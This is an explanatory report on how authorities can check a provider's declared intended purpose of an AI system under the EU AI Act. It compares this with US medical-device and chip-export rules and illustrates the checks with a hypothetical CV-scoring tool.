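# How regulators can verify the declared intended purpose of an AI system

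## What an intended purpose is and why legal duties depend on it

The intended purpose of an AI system is the use for which its maker offers it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024, this purpose largely determines whether a system carries heavy legal duties or almost none. United States law uses similar concepts in two other areas. A medical device maker's duties depend on the product's "intended use", and a company applying for a licence to export AI chips must state their "end use", meaning what the foreign recipient will do with them. In each case, the authority must decide whether to believe a statement from a company that stands to gain from one answer over another.

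### Why purpose decides the class

Software that compares faces can group a family's holiday photos by who appears in them. Nearly the same code, connected to a police database, can identify suspects. If the software makes a mistake, the family finds a photo in the wrong folder, but the police may jail the wrong person. A rule that applied to the software itself would have to treat both uses alike, so it would either impose needless paperwork on the photo album or allow the police tool without adequate checks.

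The AI Act attaches its duties to how a system is used. Its list of sensitive uses includes remote biometric identification but not sorting holiday photos. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, describes remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a reference database. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces this use-based approach to EU product safety law.

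A system's intended purpose also determines how it should be tested. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so nobody can say whether a face matcher is accurate enough without knowing what it is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), purpose therefore matters both for a system's class and for compliance with the duties that come with that class. A company that misstates the purpose to get a class with fewer duties will also test its system against the wrong purpose.

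Classifying AI systems by capability instead of purpose works badly for general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. A system that can draft a wedding speech can usually rank job applicants too, so a capability test would put nearly all general-purpose systems in the strictest class. A purpose test avoids this, but it relies on a description written by a party with a stake in the classification.

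EU legislators seem to have noticed the drawback of relying on declared purpose. Their amendments of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still use intended purpose as a test, but in two places they pair it with a second test that a company cannot avoid by description alone. The first is the definition of a "safety component", which often decides how the Act treats AI inside regulated products. A component qualifies if its purpose, as the maker determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but also if its failure would endanger health and safety. The second is the new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. As the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a readable edition of the amendments, sets out, a company may not market a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate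 safeguards and whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, purpose remains the main test.

### Actors, risk classes and dates

The "provider" is the person or company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The "deployer" uses the system in its professional work. A "market surveillance authority", normally a national body, checks whether systems on the market comply with the Act. For some systems the Commission's AI Office does this, mainly where the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

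The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment before sale. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* gives chatbots as an example. The Act imposes hardly any duties on most remaining software.

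An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless the provider can rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk.

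The provider decides for itself which class applies, and the authority supervises that decision.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Route | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

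Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before that date can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act therefore has no enforcement record on high-risk classification, and experience of how well authorities can check a declared purpose has to come from older regimes, mainly medical devices and export control.

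### Three legal notions of purpose

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies for its system, including the setting and conditions in which customers are to use it. The evidence for it comes from the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

The American definition for medical devices is broader. The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show this intent.

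In export control, the exporter declares how someone else will use the goods. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports. According to the form's instructions in the eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, the applicant must name the "ultimate consignee", the party that will receive the goods, and the end user if different. The applicant cannot name a bank or freight forwarder as the ultimate consignee. The applicant must also describe the end use in detail, and BIS does not accept words such as "research" or "manufacturing".

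| | Intended purpose (EU AI Act) | Intended use (US medical devices) | End use (US export control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The provider | The company responsible for the labelling | The exporter, relying largely on what the buyer tells it |
| To whom | Customers; the authority, if it asks for the documents | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the product needs its review; customers | BIS |
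| When | Before the system goes on the market, and in every later statement about it | Before sale; later claims can change the intended use | In the licence application, before shipment |
| What a false declaration gains | Freedom from the high-risk duties | A lighter review, or none | A licence that BIS would otherwise refuse, or shipment without a licence |

The authority starts with much more information in some columns than in others. BIS has a completed form. An EU authority may have nothing, because a provider that considers its system outside Annex III altogether need not notify anyone. A provider that invokes Article 6(3), however, must register the system and document its reasoning. The FDA falls somewhere in between. It approves or clears most devices for a particular intended use described in the labelling, according to The National Law Review, and a maker that in fact intends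 another use can face civil or criminal penalties for a "misbranded" product.

Export control also treats purpose differently. Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its measurable performance and destination, and its end use then affects the licensing decision. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, with limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. An exporter that wants to sell them to China must confirm, among other things, that the chips are not for military or weapons uses. It must also list the intended cloud customers who will use the chips remotely and are located or headquartered in China or seven other countries. BIS reviews an application case by case if it includes all the required certifications, and otherwise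 presumes that it will refuse the licence.

Remote customers matter because a company in one country can use a chip located in another. Since 19 November 2026, a further control has covered data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

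A Los Angeles prosecution shows how declaring a false destination could help a smuggler avoid a licence requirement. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that shipments of Nvidia equipment allegedly bound for China were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time. Both do now, except where the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. A smuggler therefore now has less to gain from falsely naming either country and more to gain from misrepresenting the buyer.

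The notions also differ in what would make a declaration false. The AI Act's definition refers only to what the provider supplies. On a literal reading, if a provider writes the same narrow purpose into every document, that is the system's intended purpose, whatever the software does. The European Commission rejects part of this conclusion in its draft guidelines, which say that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose overall presentation promotes them. But that test still concerns presentation, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how far a product's design may contradict its documents. The problem is smaller under the US device rule, which treats design as evidence of intent. It hardly arises in export control, where the end use is a fact about what the recipient does, but an exporter can sincerely declare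 an end use and be wrong.

### Three gaps between a declaration and the facts

A provider might declare that its face-matching software sorts private photo albums. This declaration can differ from the facts in three places, and each requires different evidence.

**What the provider says elsewhere.** The instructions mention family albums, but a brochure for a police trade fair shows the software picking a face out of camera footage. An authority can show this discrepancy from documents, websites and sales talks, without examining the product. The evidence is easy to collect, but a provider that words its materials carefully will leave none.

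**What the product is built to do.** In this case, every document describes a product for albums, but the software accepts a list of faces from outside and raises an alert when one of them appears. Regulators can discover this only by examining the product's outputs, settings, code or training data. Interpreting such a feature is harder than finding it. Accurate face matching is weak evidence of an undeclared purpose, because an album needs it too. An alert function that no album owner would want is much stronger evidence. The objectives built into a system can also differ from its intended purpose without anyone having lied, a possibility acknowledged in the Act's explanatory text (Future of Life Institute edition).

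Customers may use a system for something other than its intended purpose. For example, a detective agency might use software to trace debtors, although the product and its documentation both fit family albums. The evidence is with the customer, in its usage logs, working practices and staff, and the provider may know nothing about it. The Act calls some of this conduct "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

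Finding no discrepancy in one comparison is weak evidence that the other two will show none. For example, an authority will not learn about the alert function by reading every brochure, and a laboratory will not discover the detective agency by examining the source code.

### False declarations and later departures

An inspector who finds the photo software at the detective agency cannot tell from that alone whether the provider lied. The provider may have had such agencies in mind all along and written "family albums" to stay out of the high-risk class, or it may have meant what it wrote and the agency decided to use the software differently.

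Under the AI Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. The original provider must then help the new one with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider therefore benefits from including this restriction in its terms even if it expects customers to ignore it, so the restriction is only limited evidence of the provider's sincerity.

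American device law also allows for changes in intended use after sale. A distributor that intends a new use for a device must supply labelling for it, but a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device in another way does not alone prove that the manufacturer intends that use. In export control, some applications need a signed statement from the buyer. Under the eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, the signatory must have personal knowledge of the statement's contents and control over the goods. If the facts or the buyer's intentions change, the buyer must promptly send a new statement, even if the first was true when signed.

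An authority needs dated evidence to tell whether a provider lied about the intended purpose or the system's use changed later. An alert function in the first version sold, or an email to detective agencies from before the launch, suggests that the declaration was false from the start. A function that the customer added suggests that the use changed later. In an intermediate case, the provider declares its purpose honestly, then discovers that customers are using the system for something else and begins to build features for that use, so that at some point the declaration stops being true.

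### A hypothetical example: the CV tool

A company sells a software tool to 300 employers and declares that the tool converts CVs to a standard format. The output also includes a "match score". Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the employers are the deployers.

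## Collecting and comparing what the provider has declared

The CV tool's provider may well be right to treat it as ordinary software if it only reformats documents, but the tool serves a high-risk use if the provider means employers to use the match score to choose whom to interview. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. An authority can most easily find out which description fits by gathering everything the provider has written about the tool and looking for contradictions.

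### Where providers state a purpose

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as the documents named in the Act's definition of intended purpose. An authority should also check tender responses, investor presentations and the EU's database of AI systems, because a company may describe the same product differently to different readers.

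It is unclear whether an investor presentation falls within the legal definition. The Act refers to "promotional or sales materials and statements", as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This could mean only statements that promote or sell the product. The Commission's draft quotes the same definition with a comma before "and statements", which makes it easier to read it as covering any statement. The comma is probably a mistake, and it matters little because, even if the definition excludes the presentation, the authority can use the presentation as a reason to request documents that the definition does include.

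The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to write detailed technical documentation. For other systems, where the authority most needs documentation, it depends largely on what the company wrote for commercial reasons.

Sales presentations and tender responses can be better evidence of intended purpose than a compliance file. Lawyers write terms of service to limit liability, whereas a sales presentation has to give an employer a reason to buy, and few employers would pay much for reformatting alone. A tender response is even better evidence, because in it the provider answers a need that the customer had already written down. Investor presentations need more caution, since they often describe products that do not exist yet.

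Customers' filings may also conflict with what the provider has declared. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that from 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results. If a city council files such an assessment for the CV tool while the provider maintains that the tool is not high-risk, the authority has a lead without having to search for one.

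### What the EU database will show

In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the duty to register systems exempted under Article 6(3) in the EU database. The Council wanted to keep the duty, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes a parliamentary position that also rejected its removal. The final law of July 2026 kept registration but deleted points 7 and 9 from the information required by Annex VIII, Section B. Point 7 was a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 was the list of member states where the system is available.

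An entry will still contain the system's name, its intended purpose, its market status and the exemption condition the provider relies on. For the CV tool, the authority could see which of the four conditions the company invokes, but not why a tool that produces a match score should meet it. A Portuguese official could not tell from the entry whether the company sells the tool in Portugal.

To learn the reasoning, the authority must now request the provider's assessment. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document it before the system goes on the market and to give it to national authorities on request. The authority should ask for the version that existed at launch, with its date and any later revisions, because an assessment written after the request is poor evidence of what the provider believed when it started selling the system. If the authority doubts the reasoning, it can evaluate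 the system itself under Article 80.

The main argument for ending registration is that providers would no longer have to fill in a form about systems they have assessed as posing no significant risk, while the authority could still request the assessment. Registration also does little to expose a dishonest provider, which can stay out of the database by claiming that its system falls outside Annex III.

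Supporters of registration can reply that an authority needs to know which companies to ask. The European Union legislators accepted this, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". A public entry also lets a rejected job applicant, a trade union or a competitor see the claim and challenge it. The case for registration seems stronger, even though some providers are dishonest, because an authority can investigate a product that looks like a hiring tool but has no entry. Deleting the summary is harder to justify. The provider must write down its reasons anyway, so copying a few sentences into a form would take very little effort, while the authority now has to send a letter to learn even the outline of those reasons.

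The registration duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk and requires the written assessment, has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a provider can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register, and an authority cannot insist on seeing an assessment under Article 6(4).

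### How the Commission reads a provider's materials

Once the authority has the statements side by side, it has to decide what intended purpose they declare when read together. The European Commission proposed a way to do this on 19 May 2026, in paragraphs 10 to 13 of its draft guidelines.

Paragraph 10 restates the Act's definitions. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe unambiguously what their system does and the contexts in which they intend customers to use it.

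Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning promote it, and any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. Under paragraph 13, a provider unsure of its system's classification can ask the authority or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

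Paragraph 12 of the draft makes vague wording risky. If a company calls its product "an assistant for HR teams", that description can itself bring hiring into the intended purpose, whereas under the definition alone the authority would have to prove that the company meant hiring. To keep hiring out, the company has to commit to limits that an inspector can check.

The paragraph doesn't fully fit the Act's definition of intended purpose, though. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is. The Commission can defend this where a provider advertises a tool for everything, because that includes hiring. Its argument is weaker where the provider only failed to mention hiring, since the Act defines purpose by what the provider specified. A provider with enough at stake could take that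 point to the Court of Justice.

Whatever happens to paragraph 12, providers will have reason to write exclusion clauses, because a clear clause also frees them from the duty to help a customer that turns the system into a high-risk one. The amendments of July 2026 added breaches of that duty to the list of infringements punishable by fines, according to the text published by the European Union.

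The guidelines are late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the blog of Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. It plans to consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, before adoption. Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting does not mention the guidelines, and the next meeting is due in early March.

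The wording of paragraph 12 may therefore still change. In the meantime, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach even though it does not bind them. Secure Privacy advises any provider that departs from the guidelines to keep a file explaining why.

### Comparing the documents for the CV tool

Suppose the authority has found eight sources on the CV tool. All the wording is hypothetical.

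| Source | Wording | Implied use |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | "Converts CVs into your standard format." | Formatting |
| Terms of service | "Customers may not use the service to evaluate applicants." | Excludes recruitment decisions |
| Technical note | "Match score: similarity of CV to job advertisement, 0 to 100." | Comparing applicants with a job |
| Website | "Spend your time on the right people." | Unclear; perhaps selection |
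| Sales presentation | "See your ten best applicants first." | Ranking applicants |
| Response to a city's tender | "The tool pre-sorts applications by suitability." | Filtering applicants |
| Investor presentation | "We will replace first-round screening." | Selection, possibly in a future version |
| EU database | No entry | No claim to the Article 6(3) exemption |

The terms of service forbid a use that the sales presentation promotes, so the exclusion fails under paragraph 12. The website slogan would prove nothing on its own. The tender response is the strongest evidence, because in it the company told a particular customer that the tool would sort applications by suitability.

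The technical note defines the match score as a comparison with the job advertisement. Without that definition, the score could have had an innocent meaning, because a converter might measure how closely the reformatted CV matches the original as a sensible quality check. An authority that had only the user interface would have to ask the company or test the product to find out which comparison the score makes.

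A more careful company would not have written the sales presentation or the tender response, and might have left the score undefined in its technical note. The authority would then have a converter with an unexplained score, an exclusion clause, a vague slogan and an investor presentation about the future. Paragraph 12 would be much harder to apply, because little in the customer materials would promote the excluded use. To establish what the score is for, the authority would have to examine the product or ask employers how they use it.

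So comparing documents works best against companies that are careless or whose lawyers and salespeople do not coordinate. There may be many such companies, since it is hard to sell a hiring tool without telling employers that it helps with hiring. But no authority has yet tried the method on high-risk classification under the AI Act. The closest evidence comes from a study that compared the marketing of medical devices with their US clearances.

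### Descriptions specific enough to check

An inspector can check a description if some observation would show it to be false. A single score in the output would disprove "converts CVs from PDF or Word into the employer's template, without comparing, scoring or ordering applicants", but no observation could contradict "supports HR teams with AI". American export officials apply a similar standard when they reject "research" as a description of end use.

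A useful description of the CV tool would cover its input, its output, who reads the output and what they decide with it. The decision matters most for classification and is easy to leave out. A score is harmless if a clerk uses it to find files that need reformatting by hand, but the use is high-risk if a recruiter relies on the score to decide whom to call.

Exclusions need the same precision. A recruiter would have to know Annex III to follow "Not for high-risk uses". A clearer exclusion is "Do not use the output to select, rank or reject applicants", which a recruiter can follow and an inspector can compare with the product's features. A company can still lie precisely and consistently, and its documents will then agree with one another, but a test of the product could disprove the claim.

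### Keeping dated evidence

The authority should copy the provider's public material before sending its first letter, because a company can quickly rewrite its website. For each page, it should record the address, the date and time, an image of the whole page and the underlying file. It can also compute a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file. This lets the authority show later that its copy is unchanged, but not that the page was online on the date claimed. An independent archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, can help establish the date and may hold versions from years earlier.

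Web archives miss pages behind a login, text inside the product and slides shown on sales calls. Customers may have kept copies of these, which the provider cannot edit. Each of the 300 employers may have a contract, a presentation and some emails. Old manuals and release notes can show when the match score first appeared.

Regulators also need to copy entries from the EU database. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their entries up to date, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* (2024), so today's entry may differ from last year's.

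For systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain relevant data and documents. EU legislators gave it this power in addition to those of an ordinary market surveillance authority. The AI Office has five years to act, counted from the end of the infringement if the infringement is continuing, so the relevant sales material may be much more than five years old by the time anyone needs it.

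Dated versions also keep a provider from choosing whichever history of its system suits the question. Suppose the CV tool went on sale in 2026 and the authority investigates in 2029. If the tool had the match score from the start, the company may still benefit from the exemption for systems already on the market, but its description of the tool as a mere converter was always false. If the company added the score in 2028, the original description may have been honest, but the new function may count as a significant design change that ends the exemption.

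If a provider deletes the offending slides after receiving a letter, employers who were shown them when they bought the tool will probably go on using it to rank applicants. The authority should therefore ask what the provider has told its existing customers as well as reading the new website.

### Chatbots and other general-purpose systems

Blanket exclusions are most tempting for providers of general-purpose AI systems. A chatbot can rank job applicants, assess borrowers and mark exams. Its provider could forbid every use listed in Annex III in one sentence, whereas complying with the high-risk duties would mean testing the chatbot for each of those uses.

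One objection to paragraph 12 is that it makes every chatbot high-risk. Companies advertise chatbots as useful for almost anything, chatbots can rank CVs, and any provider can foresee that some customers will ask them to. If that were enough, the guidelines would introduce the capability test that the Act avoids. Providers would have to manage the risks of hiring, lending and education even if hardly any customers used their chatbots for these purposes.

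The draft rule applies only where the provider does not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses. A chatbot provider has a good case for staying outside the high-risk class if its usage policy specifically forbids ranking job applicants and the rest of its materials are consistent with that limit. Publishing a sample prompt for shortlisting candidates, or a success story about a recruitment agency, weakens that case.

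A harder case is a provider that combines the slogan "ask it anything" with a detailed list of forbidden uses. The draft's general principles do not settle whether such a slogan effectively promotes using the product for hiring. If it does, the objection is largely right in practice, because few chatbot companies will stop advertising how versatile their product is. If it does not, a well-written policy page may be enough, and the exclusion will demand little more of the provider than it did before. The final guidelines would be more useful if the Commission decided this case explicitly.

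A successful exclusion moves the burden to customers. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants, against the provider's policy, may take on the provider's duties. The Commission expressly applies this rule to general-purpose systems in paragraph 14 of the draft. The employer would then have to document and test a system it did not build, without any right to the provider's documentation. Few employers could comply, and many would not know they had to. Before accepting such an exclusion, an authority should ask what the provider does to enforce it.

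If a chatbot's provider also developed the underlying model, the AI Office will usually make this assessment, and it can order the provider to explain the system and give access to it. National authorities normally supervise a start-up that builds a hiring assistant on another company's model. The start-up's documents are easier to judge, because a company that sells only a hiring assistant cannot plausibly deny that it intended the product for hiring.

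## Checking a claim that a system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system that serves an Annex III use but does not pose a significant risk, and the provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. For example, a start-up that sells only a hiring assistant can hardly deny that the assistant is for hiring, but it can still argue that the assistant does too little to pose a significant risk. An authority can check the provider's decision with four questions, best asked in order because an early answer often makes the rest unnecessary.

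### Four questions in order

The authority first checks whether Annex III lists the use. The annex names eight areas, such as education and law enforcement, but covers only specific uses within each. In employment, point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets this to include systems that appreciably influence a hiring decision, for example by scoring applicants, even if they do not make the decision themselves.

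The next check is for profiling, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever exemption its provider claims. The Act takes the term from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A system that uses facts such as age or height to predict how well people will do a job is profiling them, but one that only sorts them by those facts may not be. The rule applies only to Annex III systems, so profiling listeners to guess their tastes does not make a music service high-risk.

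If the system does not profile people, the authority asks which of four conditions the provider relies on. The system needs to meet only one. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that could be exempt | Where the exemption stops |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
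| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | A substantially different result, or a change in anyone's legal or economic position |
| (c) Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases, or replacing an assessment without proper human review |
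| (d) A task preparatory to an assessment | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a claim | A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case |

The Commission wants all four conditions to be read narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 6, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, also lets the Commission add a condition if reliable evidence shows that some Annex III systems are harmless, and requires it to delete one if evidence shows that this is needed to maintain the level of protection.

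The last question is whether the output materially influences a decision, though the legal role of influence is not entirely clear. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and then says this applies where a system meets any of four conditions. A provider could argue that once its system performs a narrow procedural task, influence is irrelevant. The European Commission accepts that there is no separate risk test, but it uses influence to interpret the conditions, so a task that shapes the outcome would not count as narrow or preparatory. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the phrase about influence would have no effect. A system that meets none of the conditions is not exempt, even if customers barely look at its output.

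### What the sequence gives for the CV tool

The CV tool might still serve a listed high-risk use even if the company describes it accurately. The European Commission suggests that software which only converts the format of job applications may perform a preparatory task under Article 6(3), and a system needs that exemption only if it serves a listed use. The company would then be exempt from the heavier duties, but it would still have to register the tool and write an assessment. On that reading, the missing database entry would be a breach even if the company's account is true, once the registration duty takes effect. This reading is less certain because the Commission says in its next paragraph that software displaying an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the list altogether.

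The match score, which compares a CV with a job advertisement, makes the case much easier. The Commission places tools that assess how well a candidate's profile fits the job description within point 4(a). The score is probably also profiling, because it is produced by automated processing of personal data in the CV and estimates how well someone suits a job. The company could reply that it compares two texts and does not judge the applicant, but an employer has little reason to care how closely a CV matches an advertisement unless it is choosing between applicants.

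Without the profiling argument, the authority would reach the same result but would need more steps. Scoring is not a narrow procedural task. Nobody has assessed the applicants before the tool scores them, so there is no earlier assessment for it to improve or compare with past decisions. The company would almost certainly argue instead that scoring is a preparatory task.

### "Preparatory" scores and human reviewers

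"Preparatory" is the easiest word in Article 6(3) to stretch, because in ordinary language everything that happens before a decision prepares it. The European Commission looks at the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. A system that shows an official the relevant legal provisions leaves the official to assess the applicant's claim, while one that shows "eligible, 82%" already provides an assessment.

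Two of the Commission's recruitment examples show how an added function can make an exempt tool high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's requirements is exempt. If it also rates CVs against that description and recommends candidates, it is high-risk. An inspector can check for this kind of evaluation by comparing the outputs for two applicants. Different degree categories may be purely descriptive, but an output that places one applicant ahead of the other evaluates them. The order of a list can do this even without a visible score. Entering the same applications in a different sequence would show whether the software is sorting them.

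In the Commission's view, human review does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for. A recruitment system can therefore be on the list even if, as some providers will point out, a recruiter makes every decision. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if providing that oversight made a system no longer high-risk. The reviewer's role is relevant only as evidence of what task the system performs, for example that it improves work a person has already finished.

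One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool that rates applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but an employer with many applications may drop the "high risk" ones before anyone opens them. An inspector can test a claim of human review by dividing the time available by the number of applications. A recruiter with one hour for 400 applications has nine seconds for each. The inspector can also check whether the interface shows the score before the CV and how hard it is to reach an applicant near the bottom of the list. To find out whether recruiters actually overrule the score, the inspector needs the employers' records.

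### Split workflows and denials of profiling

An inspector who looks at one product at a time will miss that a provider has divided its system. Suppose the CV company replaces its tool with three. One turns CVs into structured data, another measures how far two texts overlap, and the last sorts a table by any column. Each description sounds harmless on its own. The European Commission would assess the three tools as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. It applies the same rule to AI agents, which are programs that carry out linked tasks with some independence. A module can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case.

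The inspector can see the whole system by following one job application from its arrival to the interview invitation and noting every piece of software that handles it. A shared login, a bundle price or a ready-made connection between the modules suggests a single system. The rule is harder to apply if three companies supply the modules and the employer connects them, because perhaps no supplier intended the combination. Agents add a further difficulty because they can choose their next step while running, so the logs may contain the only complete description of the workflow.

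A provider can also deny profiling by saying that its software scores documents rather than people, or that it never sees names. Removing names makes little difference if the employer can link each score to an applicant, as it must to invite anyone to an interview. Labels such as "high fit" are better evidence of profiling, because they show what the customer should conclude about the person.

Sometimes the provider overlooks some of the people its system evaluates. In another of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from past hiring patterns during a recruitment round. It could qualify for an exemption under condition (c), but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A system that audits past hiring decisions with anonymised data can be exempt.

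All four conditions in the Act depend on what the system is "intended" to do, whereas the profiling rule applies if the system "performs" profiling. This difference helps the authority, because a provider cannot change what its software does by redrafting a manual. The Commission weakens this advantage by telling providers to ask whether their system is intended to evaluate people. Its approach has some basis, since data protection law also defines profiling partly by its objective. Still, an authority that can show that the software evaluates applicants should rely on the word "performs" in the Act.

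### Convenience or safety

An AI component of a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment, so a manufacturer may prefer to call it a convenience feature. The July 2026 amendments made that label more attractive by adding Article 6(1a), under which a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. According to recital 7 of the amendments, placing AI inside a regulated product does not in itself give it a safety function.

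Article 6(1b) limits the use of that label. Its failure test overrides Article 6(1a), so a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. Recital 7 explains the purpose test but doesn't mention failure, so a manufacturer that quotes only the recital omits the part most likely to hurt its case.

The Commission's draft on Annex I predates these changes, but its examples probably still hold. According to datalawgy, AI that monitors gas concentrations in explosive environments is a safety component, and AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not. Suppose the maker of a gas monitor markets its AI module as "ventilation optimisation" because it also saves electricity. The inspector should ask what happens if the module gives a wrong reading or none at all. If gas builds up, Article 6(1b) applies. If an independent alarm shuts the equipment down in time,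 the module's failure may endanger nobody, and the maker has a fair argument that the module is not high-risk. The best place to check is the maker's hazard analysis, because a module listed there as the safeguard against an explosion is a safety component.

The amendments took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act, so most of the corresponding duties for machinery makers will be in machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover AI that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk, so machinery makers have as much reason as before to avoid the word "safety".

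### Staying outside Annex III

A provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption accepts that its system serves a use listed in Annex III. A provider can make a stronger claim, that the system's purpose falls outside Annex III altogether, without registering the system or writing down its reasons. Regulators then have less of a record to check.

Claims that a system is not high-risk are often true. The European Commission excludes onboarding assistants, general employer advertising and software that helps job seekers improve their own CVs from the high-risk recruitment category. For other claims, the authority needs to check what data the product uses. Annex III covers credit scoring of natural persons, for example, but not of companies. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but in its example, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not evaluating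 a natural person if it uses only business data. If a vendor describes such a product as business scoring, the authority therefore has to find out whether it also uses data from the owner's private accounts.

Article 80, the special procedure for misclassified systems, does not clearly cover these providers. Its first paragraph applies to a system that the provider has classified as not high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)". The article's title refers more broadly to classification "in application of Annex III", but a title is a weak basis for ordering a company to act.

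The authority has other powers, though. A system with a listed purpose and no valid exemption is high-risk by law, whatever its provider calls it, so the provider is breaching its duties and the authority can fine it under Article 99. The authority can also demand information and carry out inspections under the EU's market surveillance regulation. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires it to evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the provider has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 80 sets no such limit, so a provider that avoided the exemption procedure could have less time to comply.

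If deployers can use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose and national authorities have sufficient reason to think it is non-compliant, Article 75(2) requires the authorities to work with the AI Office, even if the provider has not claimed an exemption.

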